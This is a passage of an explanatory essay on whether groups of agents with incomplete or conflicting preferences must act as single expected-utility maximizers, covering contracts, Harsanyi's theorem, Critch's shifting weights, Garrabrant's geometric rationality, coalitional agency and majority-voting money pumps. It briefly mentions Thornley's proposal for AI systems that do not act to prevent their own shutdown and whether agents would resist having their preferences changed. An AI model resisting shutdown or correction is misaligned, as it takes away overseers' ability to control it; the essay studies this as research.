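We start with each option in its own box. We merge two boxes if the group has no preference between anything in one and anything in the other, and continue until no more boxes can merge. For any two remaining boxes S and T, the group then prefers some option in one to some option in the other. Suppose it prefers t, in T, to s, in S, and let r be another option in S. The group must have a preference between r and t, because otherwise s, t and r would be a strongly incomplete trio. It can't prefer r to t, because it prefers t to s and so would also prefer r to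 s, but it has no preferences between options in the same box. So it prefers t to r. Repeating this step shows that the group prefers everything in T to everything in S. We can therefore number the boxes from worst to best and use each box's number as the utility of the options in it.

For example, under the contract with q = 1/3, the draw releases David from his promise two times out of three. The group still won't swap anchovy for pepperoni or the reverse, but it now prefers both to mushroom. Anchovy and pepperoni therefore go in the same box, and the group acts as if it were indifferent between them.

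Adding a new option can undo that indifference. If someone adds a pepperoni pizza with a slightly better crust to the menu, David will still refuse to give up anchovy for it. The group prefers the better pepperoni pizza to the ordinary one but has no preference between anchovy and either, so its preferences are strongly incomplete again and it needs another contract. How complete a group's preferences are therefore depends on which options its members considered when they last negotiated.

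Also, the utilities in this proof only rank the options, so they determine which pizza the group will choose but not how it will choose between gambles. Full coherence requires a utility function whose expected value the group maximizes.

### What the members need to know and agree on

The diners in the model consider only the next pizza when they trade, yet they sign a contract entirely for the sake of later trades. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this can happen if someone farsighted sets the preferences of shortsighted traders. A designer might do this, and evolution or a training process could have the same effect.

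Alternatively, the members could be farsighted throughout. If many vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, David and John should want a mushroom pizza to trade, even though neither much likes it. But its value to them falls as time runs out, or if they learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. So a contract between farsighted members would have to be a policy that responds to time and new information, rather than a fixed ranking of pizzas.

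The diners also need similar beliefs about future offers. Suppose John thinks they have a 50 percent chance of starting with mushroom, while David thinks the chance is 10 percent. If John's promise is certain to bind, David will agree to a q of at most 2/9, because he expects to give up anchovy often and get little in return. John will insist on at least 1/2, so no contract of this form suits them both. Wentworth and Lorell note that people with different beliefs can also bet with or insure each other, which might rescue the argument, but they don't work out how.

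Sometimes nobody knows enough about the offers for a contract to help. Thornley imagines a designer choosing preferences for a shortsighted agent that has no preference between two things, such as the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Half the time, the agent can take either the egg or an album that it could later exchange for a better egg, so taking the egg is a mistake. The other half of the time, the roles of the egg and album are reversed, so taking the album is a mistake. If the agent takes the egg with probability p, it makes a mistake with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so giving it a preference between egg and album would not make mistakes rarer.

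The contract must also be binding, because once the group has anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David loses 1 by keeping his promise and gets nothing more in return. Soares's million-dollar agreement has the same problem, because the person who has to pay the dollar already knows that the million is going to someone else. Soares expects capable agents to keep such agreements without enforcement, because he expects them to use what he calls logical decision theory. Under this theory, roughly, an agent follows the policy that does best overall, even when one step brings a loss. Agents who decide in some other way, or who can't tell whether their partner uses this theory, would need courts, shared code or some other way to enforce the deal.

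Even if the contract binds, the group's members have to agree on how to divide the gain. In the example where the group starts with anchovy three quarters of the time, David gains 0.25 − 0.375q and John gains 0.75q − 0.125, so any q between 1/6 and 2/3, not just 1/3, leaves neither worse off. Within that range, David would prefer 1/6, which gives him the whole gain, and John would prefer 2/3. They can't settle this by maximizing the sum of their utilities, because those utilities have no common scale.

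Wentworth raised this problem in the dialogue, and Soares replied that the group needs extra information, such as what each member considers fair. For example, he suggested that each side get a utility halfway between its best and worst deals. For the diners, this gives q = 5/12, at which David gains about 0.09 and John about 0.19. Rescaling either diner's utilities doesn't change this q. But the rule helps only if both accept it. If David insists on the q that leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged, and John insists on the halfway point, they may end up with no contract.

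Wentworth and Lorell use their argument to challenge economists, most of whom think that real markets have no representative agent. They argue that either markets do have one, or traders are leaving gains unclaimed and someone could earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts. A third possibility is that arranging the contracts would cost more than they are worth. Wentworth and Lorell expect most of the work to be designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to ordinary people and then marketing them, which could be expensive.

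### Avoiding waste without completing preferences

Wentworth and Lorell apply their conclusion to single agents as well as groups. They argue that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to commit itself to more complete ones. Moving probability from mushroom to pepperoni is plainly an improvement for David and John, because both maximize expected utility and prefer pepperoni. For a single agent with incomplete preferences, the same step requires stochastic dominance, the principle that an agent must prefer a gamble that shifts probability from worse outcomes to better ones. Francis and Gustafsson defend a version of this principle for such agents in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025).

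Thornley accepts that a shortsighted agent using a veto rule can miss sure gains, but he denies that incomplete preferences are to blame. Suppose an agent has a mushroom pizza and can get pepperoni, which it prefers, only by first taking anchovy. If it refuses anything that one of its utility functions ranks lower, it will turn down the anchovy and keep the mushroom. Thornley would have it compare whole series of trades and avoid any series if another ends in something better by one of its utility functions and worse by none. An agent that knows it can trade anchovy for pepperoni will take the anchovy, even without a contract. It can then keep the anchovy or trade it for pepperoni, since it has no preference between them.

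*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proves that a rule of this kind works much more generally. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it is strongly efficient, which Alice and Bob's market is not.

Petersen builds on a rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Bradley's rule, a chooser discards every option that she likes less than another, and then any option that she considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen applies this rule to whole plans and adds a tiebreaker. The chooser may follow any plan that remains acceptable and was not already worse than another at an earlier point. The owner of the Fabergé egg therefore never ends up with the damaged egg, which is the same result as under Thornley's rule.

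Philosophers disagree about how a rational person follows through on plans, so Petersen considers several approaches. A naive chooser picks the plan that currently looks best and reconsiders at every step. A sophisticated chooser predicts her own later choices and reasons backwards from them. A resolute chooser picks a plan at the start and sticks to it. The rule makes all of them opportunistic, even under uncertainty, although the proof for the naive chooser assumes that the chance of an event does not depend on what she plans to do afterwards. Bradley's rule without the tiebreaker is not enough to protect a sophisticated chooser. Petersen develops the work further in *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

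Gustafsson's objection to backward-looking rules also applies here, because the damaged egg is no worse than anything its prospective buyer can still get. But an engineer could build a system that follows Petersen's rule whether or not philosophers consider it fully rational.

### Whether such an agent acts as if its preferences were complete

An agent that follows Petersen's rule might still behave like a utility maximizer, so his result does not end the dispute. In a version of the diners' example, a single diner prefers one gamble to another only if both David and John would. Mushroom and anchovy are equally likely at the start. She will always swap mushroom for pepperoni, so she has four plans to choose from.

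| Mushroom for anchovy? | Anchovy for pepperoni? | David's expected utility | John's expected utility | Ranking that fits the plan, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | 2.25 | 1.75 | None |
| Accept | Refuse | 2.75 | 1.5 | Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom |
| Refuse | Accept | 2 | 2.25 | Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy |
| Accept | Accept | 2.5 | 2 | Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom |

She can't refuse both swaps, because accepting both is better by David's standards and by John's. She may follow any of the other plans, since none of those is better than another by both standards. Each of them fits a complete ranking of the three pizzas, and refusing both swaps is the only plan that doesn't.

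This is close to Wentworth's objection to Petersen. As Wentworth understands the rule, the agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the outset and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that match the plan. He thinks the agent still completes its preferences under the rule, but the rule makes it do so all at once at the beginning.

Petersen thinks this confuses what an agent happens to choose with what its preferences require. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. It arbitrarily picks the hay and starts walking, and anyone can then predict where it will end up. But it hasn't acquired a preference for hay over water, and another time it may walk to the bucket.

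The difference appears in choices outside the plan the agent is following. A diner with a complete ranking and no ties would follow the same plan every evening and pay a little to avoid being switched to another, while Petersen's diner may follow a different plan each evening and has no reason to pay for a switch. Thornley's rule also allows an agent to trade pepperoni for anchovy, trade back, and then refuse to give up the pepperoni for an anchovy pizza with a better crust. Someone who ranked every pair of pizzas and judged each trade on its own would have to be indifferent between the pepperoni and the first anchovy pizza, and would then accept the anchovy pizza with the better crust. Thornley has proposed using such gaps in an agent's ranking to design AI systems that don't spend resources on preventing or causing their own shutdown.

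Petersen also asks whether the gaps would disappear as an agent meets options it hadn't foreseen. He finds that they can shrink, but only so far. Suppose a traveler can compare two diving holidays by price, and two safaris by price, but can't compare diving with a safari. Over time she may rule out everything except the cheapest diving holiday and the cheapest safari, but her choice between those two remains open however many decisions she faces. In general, at least as many options stay open as there are groups that can't be compared with each other. In *Pick the sugar*, the philosopher Seamus Bradley also uses a choice between a diving holiday and a safari to argue that a person can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

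Wentworth also doubts that agents can know enough about future trades. When someone offers David and John anchovy for their mushroom pizza, they can't tell whether an offer of pepperoni will follow, so a rule that relies on known trades is of little use to them. Thornley replies that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a gamble. If it thinks there is an even chance of a pepperoni offer later, it can compare keeping the mushroom with a gamble between anchovy and whatever it would choose if the offer came. Petersen's theorems also allow for uncertainty and for decision problems of any finite size. Neither reply requires the agent to predict correctly. If the agent misses a gain because it never considered a possibility, the mistake comes from its beliefs, and an agent with complete preferences could make it too.

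Thornley adds that an agent that doesn't notice a missed gain has no reason to change its preferences because of it. That is true of the agent's own deliberation, but selection can work without the agent noticing. A designer who compares the results of many agents can replace the ones that keep missing gains, and a training process can penalize them. Thornley's reply doesn't address a version of Wentworth and Lorell's argument based on this kind of selection. The designer wouldn't have to fill the gaps in the agent's preferences, though, and could instead give the agent more foresight and a rule like Petersen's.

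Neither side has shown that such an agent would resist having the gaps in its preferences filled. Wentworth observed that in Thornley's examples the agent never prefers its incomplete preferences to a completed version, and is at best indifferent between them. Thornley conceded that this is a serious limitation. An agent that picks arbitrarily between egg and album loses nothing, by its present standards, if someone gives it a firm preference for the egg. So it might end up with complete preferences through a simpler design or an accident of training, even if nothing pushes it toward them.

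Petersen's result offers less of an escape for composite systems than for single agents. He notes that it concerns one agent with one set of preferences, not a group assembled from subagents. The single diner can choose arbitrarily among her three acceptable plans, but David and John can't. David's favorite gives John 1.5, less than the 1.75 he gets if both keep their vetoes, and John's favorite gives David 2, less than the 2.25 he gets if both keep them. They can both gain by accepting both swaps, or by some suitable random mixture of plans, but then each faces a possible swap that he would rather veto when it comes. To follow Petersen's rule as a group, they would first have to be able to commit to a joint plan, an ability that Wentworth and Lorell's contract already assumes.

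## Whether an efficient group must maximize one expected utility

Suppose David and John can commit to any joint plan and always agree on one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other available plan is better for one of them without being worse for the other. Contracts like Wentworth and Lorell's would also give the group a complete ranking of pizzas, but they don't determine how it chooses between gambles.

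### Harsanyi's theorem

People who expect an efficient group to maximize expected utility usually point to a theorem by John Harsanyi. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), he derived a society's utility function as a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. Mongin and Pivato state the theorem with three premises in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018).

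- Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's own preferences over lotteries satisfy the same axioms.
- The group respects unanimity. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If some members prefer the first lottery and the rest are indifferent, the group prefers the first.

Then there are positive weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

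W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

Here W(p) is the group's expected utility from p, and Uᵢ(p) is member i's. By the third premise, if each member has the same expected utility from one lottery as from another, the two lotteries are equally good for the group, so W can depend only on the members' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages each member's expected utility, and by the second premise it averages the group's too. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant, always preserves these averages, so W must have that form.

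The second premise is that the group is already coherent. The theorem therefore describes the utility function of a coherent group that respects unanimity, but it gives no reason to think a group will be coherent. It also doesn't determine the weights, because the members' utilities share no common scale. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon relax the premises by letting both the members and the group have incomplete preferences. A set of weighted sums then replaces the single one.

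Part of Harsanyi's conclusion holds without the second premise. Suppose two members share the same beliefs and can use a random draw to choose between plans. We can plot each plan as a point, with one member's expected utility on each axis. Random draws fill in the straight lines between points, so the plans form a shape with no dents. For any efficient plan, we can lay a straight line against the edge of the shape at that point, and the line's slope gives weights for which the plan maximizes the weighted sum of the two expected utilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) builds on this fact, which means that an efficient group whose members share beliefs and settle everything in one plan acts as if it were maximizing one expected utility.

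However, the bargain determines the weights. If the same members had faced different options, they might have reached a deal with different weights, and then no single utility function would fit both deals. If the members have different beliefs, the weighted sum is no longer the expected value of one utility function, because each term uses a different member's probabilities.

### When the members disagree about the facts

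In the statistician Leonard Savage's version of expected-utility theory, which economists usually apply to such cases, each chooser has personal probabilities as well as utilities. Mongin proved in 1995 that Harsanyi's premises then conflict. Suppose two members and their group all satisfy Savage's axioms, the group respects unanimity, and the members rank at least one pair of options the same way. If the members have different utility functions, they must have the same probabilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser had proved a similar impossibility result in 1979 from the axioms of social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions.

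The conflict comes from the weights. If A has weight a and gives rain a probability of 0.8, the sum multiplies A's utility by 0.8a in rain and by 0.2a in dry weather. If B thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, B's multiplier is the same in both. The sum therefore gives A more weight relative to B in rain than in dry weather. But a coherent group has one utility function, which must value a given outcome the same way in any weather.

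Critch and Russell give an example in which Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, which is in effect a bet on the color.

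With equal weights, the group ranks an even split (20 + 20) above giving one person everything (30 + 0). Yet it prefers the bet to the even split, and the bet gives one person everything whatever color the cake turns out to be. The group has chosen a plan that is certain to produce an outcome it ranks lower. This violates a much milder requirement than expected utility, which is that an option with a better result in every case is the better option. Mongin and Pivato report that replacing Savage's main axiom with this milder requirement doesn't remove the impossibility.

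One response is that the group shouldn't respect this kind of unanimity. Alice and Bob agree on the plan only because they disagree about both the color and who should get the cake, and the two disagreements cancel out. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed that a group defer to its members only on options where they agree about the probabilities of the outcomes. The group can then be coherent, with a weighted average of its members' utilities and a weighted average of their beliefs.

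Averaging beliefs has its own problem, which Mongin and Pivato illustrate with three possibilities. Two people start with probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. One then learns that the third possibility is false, and the other learns that the first is false. Each now gives the second possibility a probability of about 0.04, so their average is also about 0.04, although together they know enough to be certain that the second is true. Whatever a group ought to do, Alice and Bob are bargaining for themselves. They would both sign the contract for the bet, so a group that refused it would not be efficient.

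### Weights that follow predictions

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what every efficient plan looks like when two parties with different beliefs own a machine together. He assumed that each knows what the other believes and that they still disagree, so they have already learned what they can from each other. The machine starts with weights w₁ and w₂. After a series of observations o, it takes the action that maximizes

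w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o]

Here Pᵢ(o) is the probability member i originally assigned to those observations, given what the machine had done. Eᵢ[Uᵢ | o] is the utility member i would now expect from the action. Critch proved that a plan is Pareto efficient exactly when it follows this formula at every step for some starting weights.

Suppose the two members start with equal weights, and the machine observes an event to which the first member gave a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.5. Multiplying each member's weight by that member's probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing each by their sum, 0.65, gives new weights of about 0.62 and 0.38. If the event had not happened, the products would have been 0.10 and 0.25, and the first member's weight would have dropped to about 0.29. This is the arithmetic of Bayes' rule, which shifts belief toward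 the hypothesis that predicted the evidence better, but here it shifts how much each member's interests count.

No fixed weights can produce the cake bet, because the robot would divide the cake the same way whatever its color. It would give Alice the whole cake if her weight were above 2/3, give it to Bob if her weight were below 1/3, and halve it in between. If the weights can shift, a red cake raises Alice's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 and a green one lowers it to 0.1, so the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, as the bet requires. When the members share beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio stays the same and the robot maximizes Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

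We can still describe the robot as a single maximizer if we suppose that a hidden coin flip decides between two worlds. In one, Alice's beliefs are correct and her utility is the one that counts, and the same holds for Bob in the other. Critch shows that every efficient plan is optimal for a problem of this kind, with the starting weights as the coin's probabilities. He calls the hidden coin flip a fiction and notes that people usually consider it an error to mix facts and values this way. An observer who tracked only who gets cake would see the robot's goals change with the evidence.

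Fixed weights would make this group easier to exploit. Suppose Alice and Bob sign the bet, the cake turns out to be red, and the robot goes back to equal weights. It will then pay a small fee to replace Alice's whole cake with an even split, which the two could have had for nothing. Shifting weights prevent this, provided the loser can't cancel the deal. Critch and Russell note that such contracts depend on members being willing to uphold them after the implicit bets are settled. Members may also gain by misreporting their beliefs, a problem Critch left for later work.

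### One prize and two members

Groups whose members agree about all the facts may also have a reason not to maximize expected utility. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond compared giving something to one person for certain with letting chance decide which of two people gets it. Suppose A and B both want an indivisible prize, and each has a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it. The group can give it to A, give it to B, or flip a fair coin. Diamond thought flipping the coin was better than giving the prize to A, because it gives B a "fair shake".

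A group that is indifferent between the two sure outcomes but strictly prefers the coin flip violates independence. Giving the prize to A for certain is the same as a coin flip that A wins on both heads and tails. Replacing A with B on tails swaps one outcome for another that the group considers equally good, so by independence the value of the gamble should not change. A weighted sum gives all three options a score of 1 if the weights are equal, and ranks the favored member's sure win highest if they are unequal. The coin flip can never be strictly best, because its expected utility is the average of the other two.

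All three options are Pareto efficient, so efficiency doesn't tell the group which to choose. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* generalizes Diamond's example and shows that even a very weak concern for fair chances is inconsistent with independence.

Harsanyi replied that a group should meet the same standards of rationality as a person. The economist Amartya Sen objected that this takes for granted what those standards are, which is the point in dispute. Harsanyi also argued that B has already had a fair chance in the "great lottery of life", which could have put B in A's position. That may appeal to an impartial judge, but it gives B little reason to sign a contract now, since B already knows the outcome.

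### Multiplying expected utilities

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents, accepts the conflict and rejects independence. Under what he calls geometric rationality, a group works out each member's expected utility from a lottery L, with every utility between 0 and 1, and then takes a weighted geometric mean:

G(L) = E_L[U₁]^w₁ × … × E_L[Uₙ]^wₙ

The weights add up to 1. With two equally weighted members, this rule ranks lotteries in the same order as the product of the two expected utilities. The coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and either sure outcome scores 1 × 0 = 0. If the group instead multiplied the utilities within each outcome and then averaged, the coin flip would also score 0. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer is the special case with only one utility function.

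Unlike a weighted sum, the product rule does not require a common scale for the members' utilities, because doubling one member's utilities doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The members do have to agree on what counts as zero for each of them, and anyone whose zero is set higher gets a better deal.

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple. Alice would like to move to Atlanta and Bob to Boston, and there is an 80 percent chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would like even more. Garrabrant gives no numbers, but these fit his story:

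| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's utility | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob's utility | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

If California were not possible, the couple would choose Boston, which scores 0.30 against Atlanta's 0.16. When California is possible, they compare two plans. "California, or else Boston" gives Alice 0.5 and Bob 0.92, for a score of 0.46. "California, or else Atlanta" gives Alice 0.56 and Bob 0.84, for a score of 0.47. They choose the second, because Bob already does so well in expectation that Alice should get her way if the job falls through. Under a weighted sum, Boston beats Atlanta whenever Alice's weight is less than 4/3 of Bob's, whether or not California is possible.

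An observer who saw only one of these decisions could still find weights that fit it. The incoherence appears when we compare what the couple do with what they would have done if California had never come up.

### After the coin has landed

Suppose A has won the coin flip, and the group applies the product rule again. Leaving the prize with A scores 0 and another flip scores 0.25, so the group will pay a small fee to flip again. It will do the same whoever wins, so after ten flips it has paid nine fees for the same even chance that the first flip gave it. Such a group is a money pump. The couple have a similar weakness. If the job falls through and they reconsider from scratch, they will pay a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston, and end up with a plan they could have chosen for free.

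Vetoes would protect the prize-winner, who would refuse to flip again, but they don't protect the group from every loss. Gustafsson's *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (2021) examines rules that give priority to whoever has the worse expectation, including the product rule with equal weights. In his example, a coin flip decides whom a lopsided outcome would favor, and the group then chooses between that outcome and an even one.

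Suppose the even outcome gives each member 0.4, and the lopsided one gives 0.7 to one member and 0.2 to the other, depending on the coin flip. Under the product rule, the group chooses the even outcome however the coin lands, because 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 is more than 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. A veto would have the same effect, because the member who stands to get 0.2 would object. If the group had committed to the lopsided outcome before the flip, each member would have expected 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. By waiting until after the flip to decide, the group loses a gain that both members would have welcomed beforehand.

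The group can avoid these losses by choosing a plan at the start and keeping to it. Garrabrant's couple, for example, turn down the switch to Boston because they still count the possibility that Bob got his job, even though they now know he didn't. Such a group can't be money-pumped once the coin has landed, because it planned on that flip and doesn't want another. Like Thornley's rule about options an agent has turned down, this approach drops the premise that only what is still available matters.

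Gustafsson objects that it is arbitrary for the group to judge its plans from one past moment and not from an earlier one. For members who signed a contract, the date of signing is a natural starting point. But Garrabrant goes further and would have the couple follow the plan they would have made if they had thought about the matter in time. Spouses can disagree about what they would have agreed to, especially when the plan would leave one of them worse off.

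*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) defends choosers of this general kind, arguing that bad results over a series of choices can't establish that someone is irrational if they care about features of a gamble for their own sake. But a group that keeps paying for coin flips will run out of money whether or not it is irrational, so selection should favor groups that stick to their plans.

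A defender of expected utility can explain the same behavior without giving up independence by describing the outcomes more fully. "A wins a fair coin flip" and "A gets the prize without a flip" are then different outcomes, and the group may give the first a utility of 1 and the second 0.9. It therefore prefers to flip the coin, and has no reason to flip again afterward. One reader of Garrabrant's essay proposed treating the couple the same way, with a utility function that depends on whether Bob got the job offer.

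This works, but the resulting function depends on the history as well as on who has the prize or where the couple live. As with the relabeled contracts in the dean's office, the description is informative only if we decide in advance which parts of the history may count.

### Coalitional agency

Garrabrant's argument influenced Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher formerly at OpenAI. In 2025 Ngo proposed a theory he calls coalitional agency. It treats every agent as a coalition of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, and he hopes it will apply equally to parts of a mind, people, companies and countries.

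Ngo begins with Alice and Bob, who each value every extra cake as much as the last and want to build one expected-utility maximizer to serve them both. If its weights favor one of them, that person gets all the cakes. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to how the cakes are divided, so the smallest incentive could make it give all of Alice's cakes to Bob. Ngo finds these outcomes unsatisfactory because nothing in the combined agent separately protects each member's interests.

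A critic replied that the indifferent maximizer benefits both people in expectation. Suppose it has $90 to spend, and cakes cost $1 each for one person and $2 each for the other, with even odds on whose are cheaper. It spends everything on the person whose cakes are cheaper, so each person's expected number of cakes is 45. A maker that always gave them equal numbers would give each only 30. Two people who care only about their expected number of cakes should therefore prefer the maximizer beforehand, even though one of them will get nothing.

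Ngo accepted the arithmetic but answered that the arrangement fails when the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal, because the members can't foresee every situation and whoever ends up with nothing has a strong incentive to back out. Another critic argued more generally that members should want an efficient merger, and that efficient mergers maximize a weighted sum. Ngo replied that the members often can't build such an agent without giving one member power that the others wouldn't trust them with. He compares this to democracies, which accept some waste so that no one has to rely on a ruler's goodwill. His coalitions may therefore lack Pareto efficiency as well as coherence.

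Members also have a reason to lie about their utilities, since the combined agent acts on what they report. Ngo therefore expects them to bargain over procedures in which honesty is each member's best strategy. The simplest example is sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. For more complex agents, he suggests prediction markets to combine beliefs, auctions to choose actions, and votes to settle values. He takes Critch's shifting weights as evidence for prediction markets, since members who bet their influence on their predictions are running something like one. The claim that bargaining would lead to this combination is a conjecture, and Ngo describes the work as vague and tentative.

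One objection is that a coalition may end up ruled by one member. The members could pick a leader at random, and the leader would be an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. This is sensible when the members' aims are incompatible. A commenter on Garrabrant's essay describes two AIs, one that wants at least 60 percent of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60 percent turned into staples. A merged AI that maximized the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept an AI that serves only the winner of a coin flip, and that AI would be coherent.

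Ngo replies that choosing a leader at random is usually very inefficient. In Critch and Russell's cake example, a leader who keeps the whole cake gives each person an expected utility of 15, while an even split gives each 20. A leader bound by a promise to share would do better, but the others would need a way to enforce the promise. Ngo grants that coalitions can become dictatorships, as countries can, but argues that countries that do tend to lose out to those that don't. A critic answered that this advantage may last only until AI can do most human work. The historical comparison is too loose to settle the matter. Ngo also expects coalitions and ideal maximizers to become alike in the limit of perfect planning, so his claim is about agents short of that limit, in which he includes some far more capable than people.

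## Majority voting: how consistent members can form an exploitable group

Ngo expects coalitions to settle some questions by voting, as boards, parliaments and some ensembles of AI models already do. When every member has a veto, nobody has to accept a change they dislike, but under majority rule two members out of three can impose one on the third. This is enough to make a group vulnerable to a money pump even if each member is coherent.

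### Three housemates and a dealer

Dana, Eli and Fay jointly own painting A and decide by majority vote whether to swap it. A dealer has paintings B and C. From best to worst, Dana ranks the three A, B, C; Eli ranks them B, C, A; and Fay ranks them C, A, B. Each of them values having their first choice on the wall at $10, their second at $5 and their last at nothing.

The dealer charges each housemate $1 per swap. He first offers C for A, then B for C, and finally A for B.

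| Swap | Dana | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | No | Yes | Yes |
| C for B | Yes | Yes | No |
| B for A | Yes | No | Yes |

All three swaps pass by two votes to one, and each housemate votes for two of them. They end up with painting A again, and each is $3 poorer. Every swap is worth $5 to two housemates and costs the third $10, so over the whole cycle each housemate's gains and losses cancel out, leaving only the fees.

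None of the housemates has circular preferences, but as a group they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, just like the candidate in the dean's office. In *Social Choice Theory*, List traces this pattern to the French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

The housemates could stop the cycle with a rule that a painting they have voted out can't come back. But as Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, the result then depends on the order of the votes. If the dealer wants them to end up with B, he has them vote on A against C first. C wins, and B then beats C. With a different order, he could get them to choose A or C.

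Bar-Hillel and Margalit also observe that people don't usually call majority rule irrational, although they would readily call a person with circular preferences irrational. That seems fair to the housemates, since each of them voted sensibly, but as a group they still lost $9 to the dealer.

### Arrow's theorem

Other voting methods have related problems. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet five reasonable-looking conditions. The method must work for any set of member rankings, and the group ranking must be complete and transitive. If every member prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how members rank those two. No member may be a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's. Majority rule fails because its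 rankings can be circular. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a member's ranking, never produces a cycle, but its ranking of two options can depend on where members put a third. A veto committee gives up completeness. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to Harsanyi's weighted sum, which uses the strength of members' preferences as well as their order, and so requires someone to choose the weights.

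### Leading short-sighted voters almost anywhere

The housemates got their painting back, but a group can sometimes lose far more to an agenda setter, whoever decides which proposals the group votes on and in what order. Suppose the housemates have $90, divided equally, and a setter proposes three new divisions in turn. Each housemate votes for any proposal that gives them more than they have now.

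| | Dana | Eli | Fay | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $30 | $30 | $30 | |
| First proposal | $35 | $35 | $0 | Dana and Eli |
| Second proposal | $40 | $0 | $10 | Dana and Fay |
| Third proposal | $0 | $5 | $15 | Eli and Fay |

Every proposal passes, yet each housemate ends up with less than at the start, and $70 has disappeared.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed how general this is. He considered voters who each have an ideal point in a space of two or more issues, such as spending on roads and schools, and who prefer options closer to it. Unless the ideal points balance exactly around some center, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to almost any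 continuous preferences. The setter can therefore reach almost any outcome, including one that every voter likes less than some available alternative.

The theorems don't limit how many votes this takes. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) found in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that majority votes tend to pull outcomes toward the middle of the voters' ideal points. The closer those points come to balancing, the more steps a setter needs to move outward. Reaching an extreme outcome may take an impractically long agenda, or one that jumps wildly back and forth. The setter must also know what every voter wants, and voters must be willing to vote for very small improvements.

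Another safeguard comes from Anglo-American parliamentary procedure, where the last vote is normally between the amended bill and the status quo, so a bill can't pass unless a majority prefers it to the status quo. This protects the group from a bad sequence of amendments to one bill, but a setter who can introduce another bill afterwards can still build the chain one bill at a time.

### Whether foresight protects the group

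Most of these losses depend on voters looking only at the next vote. If the housemates know the dealer's plan, they can reason backwards as the candidate did, buy C and stop after paying one fee.

But the money pump that Gustafsson designed for people with foresight works on them too. The dealer offers to let them keep A for good if each pays $1. If they decline, he will offer a free swap of A for B and, if they decline that too, a free swap of A for C. Eli and Fay would vote for C at the last offer, so Dana and Eli would vote for B at the second. Dana and Fay would rather pay $1 to keep A than end up with B, so they vote to pay. All three lose $1, though they could have kept A for free by declining every offer.

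Some voting procedures make the group less exploitable. *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (Shepsle and Weingast, 1981) shows how strategic voting can limit the agenda setter. Option x covers option y if a majority prefers x to y, and if any option that a majority prefers to x is also one that a majority prefers to y. If the setter must announce a fixed list of proposals in advance, and the group votes on each in turn against the winner of the previous vote, far-sighted voters will never end up with an option that the status quo covers. The setter can obtain only an option that beats the status quo, or one that beats another option that does.

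This rules out any outcome that everyone likes less than the status quo. Miller (2015) explains in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that if all voters prefer x to y, then any majority that prefers a third option to x must also prefer it to y, so x covers y.

The dealer's scheme avoids this limit because the bargaining ends once the housemates accept his first offer. Under Shepsle and Weingast's procedure, they would still vote on B and C, and no order of votes could make them pay for a painting they already own. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* finds that real legislatures often use other kinds of agenda too, and that the agenda setter has more influence once these are included, even when voters are strategic.

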